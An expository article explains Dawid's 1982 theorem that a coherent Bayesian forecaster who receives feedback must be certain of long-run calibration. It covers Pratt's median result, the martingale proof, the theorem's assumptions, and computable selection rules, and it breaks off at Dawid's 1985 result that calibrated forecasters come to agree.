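# Dawid's Theorem in "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian" (1982)

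## Forecasting with feedback, and a forecaster whose medians are too low

Dawid's theorem is a result in probability theory about people who make a series of forecasts and learn how each turned out. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (A. P. Dawid, 1982) proves that if such a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another, the forecaster must be certain that those probabilities will agree with observed frequencies in the long run. A Bayesian treats a probability as a personal degree of belief and revises it on new evidence by the rules of probability. The theorem belongs as much to the philosophy of statistics as to mathematics, because few real forecasters would claim such certainty about themselves, and Dawid doubted that a rational person should.

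### The setting

Dawid's running example is a weather forecaster who states a probability each day for the next day's weather, such as a 30 percent chance of rain in Denver or a 75 percent chance that the maximum temperature will be between 63 and 67 degrees Fahrenheit. This is forecasting with feedback, because the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

Dawid writes B_i for everything the forecaster knows on day i. That includes the weather on every day through day i, the forecasts made for those days, and any other information, such as the output of a computer model. The forecaster forgets nothing, so B_i only grows.

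A coherent forecaster derives every forecast from a single probability distribution, Π, by conditioning on what the forecaster has learned. Π covers everything that may be observed, so in principle it determines before the first day what the forecaster would announce on day 50 after any possible record of the first 50 days. Each day's forecast is the conditional probability under Π, given B_i. Π does not have to describe the weather well.

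The usual argument for coherence, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti, is about bets. If your probability for rain is 60 percent, you regard 60 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If you also give 60 percent to no rain, you would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together pay one dollar, and lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Your probabilities are coherent only if no combination of bets you regard as fair is certain to lose. The addition law of probability follows from that principle, and the multiplication law follows from a version with bets that are called off if some condition fails.

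Calibration is a separate property that depends on the actual weather. It is long-run agreement between the average forecast probability and the frequency with which the forecast events occur. Researchers examine it by drawing a calibration curve. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) describes the standard method, which is to collect many forecasts, group similar ones (such as those from 0.60 to 0.69), and plot the proportion of events in each group that occurred against the group's average forecast. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. If it rained on only 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, the curve falls below the diagonal at that point.

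Good calibration does not make someone a good forecaster. A person who knew that it rains on a quarter of days and forecast a 25 percent chance every evening would be well calibrated but of little use. Dawid took calibration as a minimal requirement that people often impose, with the practical advantage that it can be checked without reference to a "true" probability of rain on a given day and without repeating the same day under constant conditions. He cited Murphy and Winkler's 1977 finding that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated, and studies by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips in which some people did poorly.

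The paper had a medical origin. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid recalls twice-yearly meetings between statisticians at University College London and clinicians at the Royal College of Physicians on "test reduction", or how to get the most from limited resources in clinical decision making. When the discussion turned to probabilistic predictions, he began to ask when such probabilities have any relationship to what one wants to know. The mathematics had a precedent in "Must Subjective Probabilities be Realized as Relative Frequencies?", an unpublished seminar paper that J. W. Pratt wrote at Harvard Business School in 1962. The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper in the same journal issue, described the theorem as an extension of Pratt's result.

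### Pratt's result on medians

Pratt's result covers a special case that needs almost no mathematics. Let X_i be the maximum temperature in Denver on day i. On the day before, the forecaster states a median for it, m_i, which is the temperature that X_i is as likely to exceed as not, in the forecaster's opinion. Let S_i be the event that X_i does exceed m_i. By the definition of a median, S_i has probability 1/2 given everything the forecaster knows at the time of stating it. (Temperature varies continuously, so an exact tie has probability zero.)

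What the forecaster knows at that time includes whether each earlier temperature exceeded its own median. The probability of S_i is 1/2 whatever the rest of the information may be, so it is also 1/2 given the earlier exceedances alone, since an average of halves is a half. For the first three days the multiplication law then gives

Π(S_1 and S_2 and S_3) = Π(S_1) × Π(S_2 | S_1) × Π(S_3 | S_1 and S_2) = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

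The outcome also has probability 1/2 of falling below the median each day, so the same multiplication gives 1/8 for "above, above, below" and for every other three-day pattern. Over n days, every pattern has probability (1/2)^n, so under Π the exceedances behave like independent flips of a fair coin.

The temperatures themselves need not be independent, since hot days tend to follow hot days. But a forecaster who believes this states a higher median after a hot day, and adjusts the medians for any other pattern they see in the weather. To the forecaster, whether each temperature exceeds its median is therefore still like an independent flip of a fair coin.

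The argument depends on forecasting one day ahead. A forecaster who stated medians a week in advance would not yet know how the last six forecasts had turned out. The probability of an exceedance, given the outcomes of all earlier forecasts, might then not be 1/2, so the multiplication would fail. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that week-ahead forecasting is an important problem but he did not know what to do with it.

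Suppose 80 of the first 100 temperatures have exceeded their medians. The number of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so 80 is six standard deviations above average. Under Π the chance of 80 or more is about 6 in 10 billion. Most people would conclude that the medians have been too low and that tomorrow's probably is too.

The coherent forecaster cannot conclude this. Under Π, the record of the 100 days, with its exceedances in their actual order, had probability (1/2)^100, and the same record followed by one more exceedance had probability (1/2)^101. The conditional probability that tomorrow's temperature will exceed tomorrow's median is the second divided by the first, which is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 after a record with 50 exceedances or none. In Dawid's words, a coherent sequential forecaster "must completely discount the possibility that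 he might be miscalibrated".

### What the forecaster can still learn

A coherent forecaster can still learn from the data. Imagine two forecasters in a place where the daily maximum temperature behaves like independent draws from a bell curve centred on 68.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10. The first is certain that the centre is 60 and knows the correct spread. This forecaster states a median of 60 every day, even though about 80 percent of the temperatures exceed it.

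The second forecaster also starts at 60 but is unsure of the centre, and describes that uncertainty with a bell curve whose standard deviation is also 10. After n days with an average temperature of a, Bayes' rule gives a median of (60 + n × a)/(n + 1). The median is 67.6 after ten days averaging 68.4, and 68.3 after 100 such days. In this weather, the share of days warmer than the forecast median soon settles close to one half.

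Both forecasters are coherent. The second learned from the run of warm days, while the first's Π left no room for learning from it. Neither can state a median and also believe it is too low. Someone who thinks tomorrow will probably be warmer than 67.6 gives that event a probability above 1/2, so their median is higher than 67.6, and a coherent forecaster would have stated that higher figure. The forecaster may change the median in response to the record, but the stated median already reflects any suspicion the record has raised.

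The same holds for the method that turns records into medians. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a machine-learning paper that reviews this literature, gives the rough reason: a coherent Bayesian is certain of the prior distribution over possible sequences, so they can treat observed miscalibration as evidence about the sequence but never as grounds for changing their method of inference. An onlooker can see that the first forecaster's certainty about 60 is the problem, but nothing that forecaster can observe will ever count as a reason to give it up.

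### Harrison's case: no feedback

Earlier writers had looked at a different task. Someone states medians for many quantities at one sitting, such as the population of the USSR, the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and learns the answers only afterwards. The quantities seem unrelated, so it is natural to treat them as independent. If 80 percent of a large number of them then exceed their medians, the assessor faces the same tiny binomial probability as the weather forecaster.

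Here, though, the forecaster has a coherent way out. In *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, Harrison (1977) called people "potentially miscalibrated" if they are unsure whether their future probabilities will agree with observed frequencies. He argued that such people will never regard any two events as independent, even if the quantities are unrelated in the world, because the same person assessed them all. Harrison thought this doubt might make the practical analysis of decisions much harder, but would not prevent rational decisions.

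Suppose an assessor states 100 medians and thinks they are equally likely to run low, giving each quantity an 80 percent chance of exceeding its median, or high, giving each a 20 percent chance. The probability that any one quantity exceeds its median is then the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 1/2, so the stated figures are the assessor's true medians. But the probability that two given quantities both exceed their medians is the average of 0.64 and 0.04, which is 0.34, compared with 0.25 under independence. The probability of 80 or more exceedances out of 100 is about 0.28. That result would not greatly surprise the assessor, who would then put the probability that the next quantity on the same list exceeds its median near 0.8.

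This assessor is coherent and does not expect to be calibrated. The assessor expects the proportion of true values above the medians to be near 80 percent or near 20 percent, and hardly ever near the 50 percent that the medians imply. In general, according to Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), a coherent assessor without feedback expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events (one in which the order makes no difference to the probabilities) if and only if the assessor views the events as independent. With feedback, a coherent assessor always expects to be calibrated.

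Feedback makes the difference because it allows the assessor's doubt to affect later medians. Suppose the same person learns each answer before stating the next median. Once the first quantity has exceeded its median, the probability that the second will exceed the figure planned for it rises from 0.5 to 0.68. The planned figure is therefore no longer a median, and the assessor must announce a higher one.

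### Why recalibrating is incoherent

Recalibration means replacing a stated probability with the frequency observed after earlier forecasts of that value. A forecaster who gave "above the median" a probability of 1/2 on 100 days, and saw it happen on 80 of them, would now give the next such event a probability of 0.8. Harrison and others had offered a Bayesian rationale for this. If a forecaster treats all events that they would initially give probability ω as exchangeable, then after a long record in which such events occurred with frequency p, they would give the next one a probability near p.

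Dawid agreed that this "seems very sensible" and asked how one person can give two probabilities to one event. The two can differ if they rest on different information, with ω coming before the calibration record and p after it. This holds for the assessor with the list of unrelated quantities, who gave the medians before learning any of the answers. But the weather forecaster's 1/2 for day 101 is conditional on everything known on day 100, including the record of 80 exceedances, so both probabilities would be conditional on the same information.

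A forecaster who assigns both 0.5 and 0.8 to the event that tomorrow's temperature will exceed the median can be made to lose money for certain. At those probabilities, the forecaster will sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens for 50 cents, and buy an identical ticket for 80 cents. The payouts cancel, so the forecaster loses 30 cents whatever the temperature.

The forecaster might answer that the 1/2 was provisional and the real forecast was 0.8. That is coherent, but the corrected numbers are now the forecasts, and a single distribution can lie behind them, so the forecaster has to regard them as beyond correction too. As Dawid pointed out, correcting the calibration curve also does not guarantee that the forecasts match the frequency of rain on other sets of days. Forecasts that look right overall may still be too low on every day that follows rain.

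The restriction applies only to the forecaster. A colleague who has watched the 100 days has a different distribution, can treat the stated medians as evidence, and can coherently assign probability 0.8 to the next exceedance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* concludes that the forecaster cannot coherently revise in response to any finite track record, however strongly it suggests miscalibration. According to the same notes, an approach that uses higher-order probabilities (probabilities about one's own probabilities) avoids this problem.

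A second argument against recalibration doesn't depend on feedback. Kadane and Fischhoff consider a rule that corrects every probability by the same fixed curve, whatever the event. If you divide tomorrow's possible temperatures into five ranges that you think equally likely, each has a probability of 20 percent. The rule must leave 20 percent unchanged, because otherwise the five corrected probabilities would no longer add up to 100 percent. Four of the ranges together have a probability of 80 percent, and since probabilities of separate ranges add, the rule must leave 80 percent unchanged too. The same reasoning with n ranges shows that the rule must leave every fraction k/n unchanged, so the only possible curve is the one that changes nothing.

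Kadane and Fischhoff's proof allows corrections that depend on the event. Someone who habitually overpredicts rain might lower the probability of rain from 80 to 70 percent and raise the probability of no rain from 20 to 30 percent, and Kadane and Fischhoff think this could produce more useful forecasts. By Dawid's argument, a coherent forecaster with feedback has no reason to make even these corrections, because the original 80 percent already takes any past overprediction of rain into account.

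## The theorem, its proof and its assumptions

In Pratt's result every forecast is 1/2. Dawid's theorem allows the forecast probability to change from day to day, and a critic can test the forecaster on almost any subset of the days.

### The statement

For each day i, let S_i be an event, such as rain, where the forecaster will know by the end of that day whether it occurred. The variable Y_i is 1 if S_i occurs and 0 if it does not. The forecast f_i = Π(S_i | B_{i−1}) is the probability that the forecaster gives S_i on the day before.

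An admissible selection is a way of choosing test days in which the decision to include day i uses only what the forecaster knows on day i − 1. A critic might fix the days in advance, by taking every Sunday, or decide along the way, by taking each day that follows rain or each day with a forecast above 90 percent. The barometer reading on the evening before is also allowed. After k days:

- ν_k is the number of days selected so far
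- p_k is the proportion of those days on which the event occurred
- π_k is the average forecast for those days.

In this example it rained on day 0, and the critic selects each day that follows a rainy one.

| Day k | Forecast | Rain | Selected | ν_k | p_k | π_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | yes | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.7 | no | yes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.3 | yes | no | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
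| 4 | 0.5 | yes | yes | 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.8 | no | yes | 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Dawid proved the following for a coherent forecaster with feedback:

**For each admissible selection, with Π-probability one, if ν_k → ∞ then p_k − π_k → 0.**

The forecaster is certain that if the selection includes infinitely many days, the gap between the observed proportion and the average forecast will shrink to zero. The condition on ν_k is needed because a selection can include only finitely many days. For example, someone who selects only days that follow a month of unbroken rain may never have many days to test. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, counts a forecaster as calibrated by default on a finite selection.

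The theorem does not guarantee that p_k or π_k converges. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 20 percent for one day, 80 percent for the next two, 20 percent for the next four, and so on in blocks that double in length. The average forecast then keeps swinging between about 40 and 60 percent. The forecaster expects the proportion of rainy days to swing with it, and the gap between the two goes to zero. Lu (2026) makes the same distinction in *One Probability, Two Roles*, noting that even forecasts that match the true conditional probabilities do not guarantee that the frequencies converge.

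### Calibration curves and credible intervals

Ordinary calibration follows from one choice of test days. Suppose we select every day whose forecast lies within a small tolerance δ, such as 0.02, of a value ω, such as 0.30. This selection is admissible because the forecaster announces f_i the day before. The average forecast π_k then always lies between 0.28 and 0.32. If there are infinitely many such days, the forecaster is certain that the proportion of rainy days among them will end up in that range, give or take an amount that shrinks to zero. If δ itself shrinks to zero over time and there are still infinitely many selected days, the forecaster is certain that the proportion converges to ω.

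The event can also change from day to day. Each evening, a forecaster might announce a 75 percent credible interval for the next day's maximum temperature, meaning a range that they think has a 75 percent chance of containing it. The range may be 63 to 67 degrees one day and 40 to 52 the next. If S_i is the event that the temperature falls in the range for day i, every forecast is 0.75 and so is every average of forecasts. The forecaster is therefore certain that, in the long run, 75 percent of the ranges will contain the actual temperature, both over the whole sequence and over any infinite admissible selection from it. Pratt's medians are the same case with 1/2 in place of 0.75.

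### The proof

Dawid's proof is a slight variant of one in William Feller's probability textbook. It uses a weighted running total of the forecaster's errors, where the error on day i is Y_i − f_i. Given what the forecaster knows the day before, the expected error is zero. For example, if the forecast is 0.7, the error is 0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, so the expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

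Let D_i be the error divided by ν_i if day i is selected, and zero otherwise. The error counts in full on the first selected day, half on the second, a third on the third, and so on. Because the selection is admissible, the forecaster knows each weight a day ahead, so D_i also has expected value zero given B_{i−1}. The sum U_k = D_1 + ... + D_k is therefore a martingale, meaning a running total whose expected next change, given everything known so far, is zero. In betting terms, U_k is the profit of someone who on each selected day buys a fraction 1/ν_i of a one-dollar ticket on S_i at the forecaster's price.

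On the four selected days in the table, D_i is 0.4, −0.35, 0.167 and −0.2, so the running total goes from 0 to 0.4, then 0.05, 0.217 and 0.017.

The next step is to show that U_k stays small on average. Its square is the sum of the squares D_i² and of cross terms, which are products of D_i and D_j for two different days. Take i to be the earlier day. By day j − 1 the forecaster knows D_i and still expects D_j to be zero, so the expected value of the product is zero. Only the squares remain. An event with probability f has variance f(1 − f), which is never more than 1/4, so the expected value of D_i² on a selected day, given what is known the day before, is at most 1/4 divided by ν_i². Over the selected days ν_i takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives

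E(U_k²) ≤ (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...) ≈ 0.41,

where E is the expected value under Π. The bound is the same for every k. Since U_k has mean zero, this expected square is its variance.

By Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem, a martingale whose variance stays below a fixed bound converges to a finite limit with probability one. To see why, suppose a trader buys U whenever it is at or below 0 and sells once it reaches 0.1. Each completed round earns at least 0.1. Trading a martingale without foresight yields no expected profit, so the expected earnings from completed rounds cannot exceed the expected loss on any unsold last purchase. That loss is at most the distance of U_k below zero, which by the variance bound averages no more than about 0.32. The expected number of completed rounds is therefore below four, however long the forecasting continues, so the probability of infinitely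 many rounds is zero.

The same argument works for any other pair of levels, so U_k cannot oscillate forever. The variance bound also prevents it from diverging to infinity, so it must converge. Ying (2022), in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, gives a version of Doob's theorems that the proof checker Lean has verified.

The last step uses Kronecker's lemma, a fact about sequences of numbers that involves no probability, to get from the weighted total back to the plain average of the errors, p_k − π_k. After n selected days, the average error equals the latest value of U minus the average of its n earlier values, including the starting value of 0. In the table, the latest value is 0.017, and the earlier values 0, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.217 average 0.167. The difference is −0.15, which matches 0.50 − 0.65 in the last row. If U converges, its latest value and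 the average of its earlier values approach the same limit, so the average error goes to zero, which proves the theorem.

### How fast the gap closes

The proof requires Y_i to be 0 or 1 only so that its variance is at most 1/4. Dawid pointed out that the proof also works for other quantities, as long as the forecaster states an expected value for each one and the variance around that value never exceeds some fixed limit. For example, a coherent forecaster who states an expected maximum temperature each day is certain that the average forecast will match the average of the actual maximums in the long run, provided the variance stays within such a limit.

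Changing the weights also gives a rate of convergence. Weights of 1/ν_i^c work for any c above 1/2, because their squares still have a finite sum. So, with Π-probability one, the gap eventually shrinks faster than 1/ν_k^α for any α below 1/2. This does not extend to α = 1/2. If the events are flips of a coin that the forecaster regards as fair, the gap after n flips has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so the gap multiplied by √n does not shrink.

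These results concern an infinitely long run. The same steps also give a bound for a finite test, although Dawid's appendix does not include it. Let the total error be the unweighted sum of the errors over the first N selected days, assuming that the selection is certain to reach N. The cross terms vanish as before and each square contributes at most 1/4, so the expected square of the total error is at most N/4. Dividing by N² shows that the mean squared gap is at most 1/(4N). The root-mean-square gap is therefore at most 0.05 for N = 100 and 0.005 for N = 10,000.

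Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, uses essentially this inequality to prove a different theorem, and notes that the 1/4 can be lowered when forecasts are far from 1/2. For example, if all 100 forecasts are 0.1, each error has a variance of 0.09 and the typical gap is 0.03.

The finite bound also limits the chance of a large gap. Under Π, the probability that the gap over 100 selected days is 0.3 or more is at most (0.05/0.3)², or 1 in 36. This crude limit holds for any coherent forecaster with feedback. For Pratt's medians, the exact probability is far smaller.

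### What fails without each assumption

The critic must select each day before seeing its outcome. Someone who selects only dry days will find that it rained on none of them, whatever the forecasts were. The same problem can arise by accident, for example if an airport keeps its forecasts only for days when storms delayed flights. Rain will then be more common in the surviving records than the forecasts implied, but this is not evidence against the forecaster.

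Feedback is just as important. In an example from Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher of statistics, a coin has either two heads or two tails, and the forecaster thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If the forecaster must forecast all 100 flips in advance, the probability of heads is 1/2 for each. These forecasts are coherent, yet the forecaster knows that the proportion of heads will be either 0 or 1, so the gap is certain to be 1/2. If the forecaster instead sees each flip before forecasting the next, the first flip shows which kind of coin it is, and every later forecast is correct. The error on the first flip leaves a gap of only 0.005 after 100 flips.

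Without feedback, the proof fails at the step about cross terms. The errors on any two flips of this coin are both 1/2 or both −1/2, so their product is always 1/4. More generally, suppose that a forecaster without feedback gives the same probability to each of N exchangeable events, and let c be the expected product of the errors on any two of them. As N grows, the mean squared gap approaches c instead of zero. For the assessor in Harrison's case whose medians might all be too low or all be too high, c is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, so the typical gap on a long list is close to 0.3.

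This also explains the condition that Kadane and Lichtenstein gave for expecting calibration without feedback. In an unlimited exchangeable sequence, c is the variance of the long-run frequency. If c is zero, the forecaster is certain of that frequency, and by de Finetti's theorem the events are then independent.

The theorem separately requires that each forecast be made one step ahead. Suppose a forecaster believes that each week is either entirely wet or entirely dry, with a fair coin flip each Monday deciding which. Asked seven days ahead, this forecaster always gives rain a probability of 1/2. A critic who selects the Tuesday after each wet Monday will find rain on every selected day, although the average forecast is 1/2. The selection uses only what the forecaster knows the day before, but the forecast was made six days earlier than that.

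Part of the result still holds under a fixed delay. If the critic selects days using only what the forecaster knew when making each forecast, the proof applies separately to each of the seven series formed by taking every seventh day, and the seven results combine. This covers the ordinary calibration curve, because the critic can sort days by forecast value as soon as the forecasts are issued. Convergence may be slower, since the same reasoning bounds the mean squared gap by 7/(4N) instead of 1/(4N).

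The forecasts must also all come from one distribution, updated by conditioning, and the forecaster must forget nothing. If a forecaster starts out certain that a coin is fair and then begins to announce 0.9 for heads on a whim, the gap approaches 0.4 under the forecaster's Π. Forgetting has the same effect as a lack of feedback, because someone who forgets each flip of Seidenfeld's coin before the next will forecast 1/2 forever. In the comment printed with Dawid's paper, Kadane remarked that perfect memory is easy to write down in mathematics but hard to achieve. He added that to have a complete Π, a forecaster would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible discovery, including new meteorological theories.

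The remaining assumption is countable additivity, a technical condition that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. The betting argument for coherence uses finitely many bets at a time, so it supports addition only for finitely many events. Without countable additivity, the convergence in the theorem can fail.

A forecaster might believe that a coin will behave like a fair coin until some flip and then land heads forever. The forecaster is certain that this change will come, but gives probability zero to its happening at any particular flip. Countable additivity rules this out, because the probabilities would add up to zero instead of one, but finite additivity allows it. After any number of flips, the probability that the change has already happened is still zero, so the forecaster keeps giving heads a probability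 of 1/2 while being certain that the proportion of heads will approach 1.

Dawid acknowledged that he had assumed countable additivity and said he believed that finite additivity would not alter the general conclusion, "if suitably interpreted". The finite bound supports him, because it involves only finitely many events at a time and so holds for this forecaster too. At every fixed N, the forecaster expects a mean squared gap of at most 1/(4N).

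### What the theorem does not assume

As with Pratt's medians, the proof does not require the events to be independent. The cross terms vanish because each forecast already uses the earlier outcomes. The events also don't have to be repeated trials of the same kind. For example, S_1 could be rain in Denver, S_2 the result of an election and S_3 a rise in the price of wheat. Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) develops a general theory of empirical probability that also doesn't require repeated trials of the same event.

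The theorem also does not assume that Π describes the world correctly. The forecaster who was wrongly certain that temperatures centre on 60 degrees satisfies every assumption, and is therefore certain of being calibrated. More generally, as Lu notes, a guarantee under the forecaster's own distribution carries over to the actual distribution of outcomes only under a further condition. One such condition is that the forecasts are also the correct conditional probabilities under the actual distribution.

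For the same reason, "with Π-probability one" cannot be strengthened to "for every possible sequence of outcomes". Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed this by imagining weather that depends on the forecast. Whenever the forecaster gives rain a 30 percent probability, for example, the actual chance is 80 percent, and every other forecast also leads to an actual chance different from the stated one. Oakes's construction works against any Π. If the forecaster says 30 percent on infinitely many days, it will almost certainly rain on about 80 percent of them, an outcome to which the forecaster's own distribution gives probability zero.

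## Laplace's rule on alternating weather, and computable selection rules

Whether a forecaster is calibrated can depend on which days the critic selects. A forecaster might believe that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days, and start with a uniform prior, which treats all values of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After r wet days out of n, the forecaster's probability of rain tomorrow is (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Dawid used as an example in 1982.

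Suppose the weather simply alternates, starting with a dry day.

| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | wet |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | wet |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | wet |

The forecast is always 1/2 on odd days, and on even days it approaches 1/2 from below. After 100 days, it has rained on 50 percent of them and the average forecast is 49 percent. The gap between these goes to zero, so the overall record is calibrated. The usual calibration curve also looks fine. A band of forecasts around 1/2, such as 0.45 to 0.55, includes every day from day 9 onwards, and a band away from 1/2 includes only finitely many days.

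A rule that selects only the days after a dry day picks out the even days. The average forecast probability of rain is 48 percent over the first 50 of these days and tends to 1/2 as more are included, but it rains on all of them.

In Dawid's own example, the critic selects the trials that follow a 1, here the days after a wet day. If the overall frequency of rain settles at some value, the average forecast on those days settles there too. The forecaster then passes only if rain is as common after a wet day as it is overall. That holds with probability one if the chance of rain is constant, but it generally fails for a Markov chain, in which today's weather affects tomorrow's chances. In the alternating case, it never rains on the day after a wet day, although the forecast for those days is always exactly 1/2.

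Dawid considered the ordinary calibration curve a poor test of the constant-chance model, because the overall frequency of rain converges under almost any process one would meet in practice. A slightly finer test exposes the problem here. Belot uses a weak condition called high-low calibration, under which forecasts must be calibrated both on the days when they are at least 1/2 and on the days when they are below 1/2. Laplace's rule fails both parts on alternating weather, since every day with a forecast of at least 1/2 is dry and every day with a lower forecast is wet.

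This does not contradict the theorem, because the forecaster's Π gives probability zero to weather that alternates forever. It gives the first ten days of the pattern a probability of 1 in 2,772, the same as any other order of five wet and five dry days. The forecasts depend only on the numbers of wet and dry days so far, so they never adjust to the alternation.

A coherent forecaster with a broader prior would notice the alternation. Suppose a Markov forecaster allows the chance of rain to depend on the previous day's weather, and puts separate uniform priors on the chance after a dry day and the chance after a wet one. This forecaster applies Laplace's rule separately to the days that follow dry days and the days that follow wet ones. The forecasts after dry days are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and those after wet days are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The errors shrink to zero, so the Markov forecaster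 is calibrated on any infinite selection from this weather.

### One selection or all of them

A critic could try many other selections, such as every third day or each day that follows two wet ones. The theorem covers each admissible selection separately. It does not establish calibration on all of them at once, though that would be a natural requirement.

To see the difference, suppose a forecaster is certain that rain behaves like flips of a fair coin, and so forecasts 1/2 every day. Any infinite weather sequence with infinitely many wet days gives a list of the dates of those days. "Select the dates on this list" is an admissible selection because, like "select every Sunday", it fixes the days in advance. If the weather does follow the chosen sequence, it rains on every selected day and the gap is always 1/2.

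For any particular list of dates, the forecaster's probability of rain on all of the first n is (1/2)^n, which goes to zero, so the forecaster gives probability zero to rain on every date in the list. But every sequence with infinitely many wet days has such a list, made up entirely of wet days. If a sequence has only finitely many wet days, the forecaster is not calibrated on the selection of every day. So for every weather sequence, the forecaster is not calibrated on some admissible selection. Calibration fails with probability zero on each selection, but there are so many selections that these failures together cover every possible sequence.

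Other forecasters face the same problem unless their forecasts become almost perfect. Suppose the forecasts miss the outcome by more than some amount ε on infinitely many days. Infinitely many of those misses must be in the same direction, and if we select only those days, the average forecast always differs from the frequency of rain by more than ε. A forecaster who is calibrated on every selection must therefore give forecasts that approach 1 on wet days and 0 on dry days. The Markov forecaster does this on alternating weather, but someone forecasting the flips of a fair coin has no chance of doing so.

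### Computable selection rules

The requirement has to cover fewer selections. Any countable family works, meaning one whose rules can be listed as rule 1, rule 2, rule 3 and so on. Each rule fails with Π-probability zero, so by countable additivity the probability that at least one fails is also zero. This argument does not work for the family of all admissible selections, because there are too many sets of dates to list.

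The 1982 paper proves its theorem for one admissible selection at a time and never mentions computability. Dawid discusses it in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985). Belot credits the two papers together with the proof that, under every prior, a failure of computable calibration has probability zero. The 1982 theorem gives this result for each rule, and it extends to all the computable rules at once because there are only countably many of them.

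A computable selection rule is one that a computer program could carry out from the record so far. Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, give the example of selecting a day if the previous two days were rainy and the forecast for it is below 0.5. Every program is a finite piece of text, so all programs can be listed by length and then alphabetically, which makes the computable rules countable. Computable calibration means calibration on every infinite set of days that a computable rule selects, and a coherent forecaster with feedback is certain of achieving it.

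This removes the difficulty with the fair coin. A program can list the dates of the wet days only if the whole sequence of weather is computable. There are only countably many computable sequences, and each has probability zero under the fair-coin distribution, so the forecaster is certain that no program will produce that list. If the weather is in fact computable, as alternating weather is, the forecaster fails the calibration test.

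Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that he "wasn't really particularly concerned with computability as such". He wanted the principle to be as broad as possible while leaving him only countably many things to think about. When Vovk suggested allowing whatever a formula of set theory could express, Dawid agreed that there could be different ways to set the limit. Vovk also pointed out that, for infinite sequences, requiring a strategy to be computable can validly replace requiring the critic to specify it in advance.

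The replacement does not work for finite records. After 100 days, a critic can always write a program that lists the wet days and selects exactly those. Computable calibration avoids this by considering only infinite selections, so no finite record can violate it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) reports that Dawid stated that the criterion has no practical use with finite data and speculated about restricted versions for finite samples.

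### Von Mises, Church and Ville

The problem of too many selections had already come up in the theory of randomness. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a limiting frequency, called a sequence of coin flips random only if heads had the same limiting frequency in the whole sequence and in every subsequence picked out by a "place-selection rule." Such a rule includes or excludes each flip based only on earlier flips.

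Dawid remarks in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004) that the original definition of a random sequence was not mathematically watertight. If every selection rule is allowed, one of them selects exactly the flips that land heads, so no sequence with a heads frequency of 1/2 qualifies as random. Abraham Wald showed that the definition is consistent for any countable family of rules, and Alonzo Church proposed using the computable rules.

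For a forecaster who always says 1/2, computable calibration is the same as this kind of randomness. Dawid's version also applies when the forecasts change from day to day and when the events are not independent. Vovk and Shen, in *Prequential Randomness*, credit him with the first definition of randomness for a record of forecasts and outcomes that does not assume a random mechanism produced the record.

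It is less clear how much Dawid took from von Mises. When Vovk raised the link, Dawid accepted that his selection rules were of the same kind as von Mises's but was not sure that von Mises had been very influential. He added that at the same time he had come across a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about converging predictions, and that the connection still fascinated him.

Jean Ville showed in 1939 that selection rules miss some kinds of non-randomness. A sequence can satisfy von Mises's requirement for all computable rules even though tails never fall behind heads, whereas with a fair coin the lead would keep changing. Ville's stronger test is a betting game. A critic starts with one dollar, bets at the forecaster's prices and never risks more than the money in hand. The forecaster fails if some computable strategy makes the critic's capital grow without limit. A critic who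 bets against Laplace's rule on alternating weather, staking everything on rain after each dry day, would have about $3,789 after 20 days.

De Cooman and De Bock (2017), in *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise*, extend the betting test to interval forecasts, such as a 40 to 60 percent chance of rain. They prove that forecasters who use intervals are also certain of passing the test. If a forecaster gives the same interval every day and passes, the frequency of rain on any infinite computable selection of days stays within that interval in the long run. For alternating weather, the only constant interval that passes is 0 to 100 percent.

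### Two calibrated forecasters must come to agree

The main result of the 1985 paper is that computable calibration forces forecasts to converge. Suppose two forecasters issue forecasts f_i and g_i for the same sequence of outcomes. Dawid proved that if both sets of forecasts are computable, meaning that a program could work them out from the record, and both are computably calibrated on that sequence, then f_i − g_i → 0.

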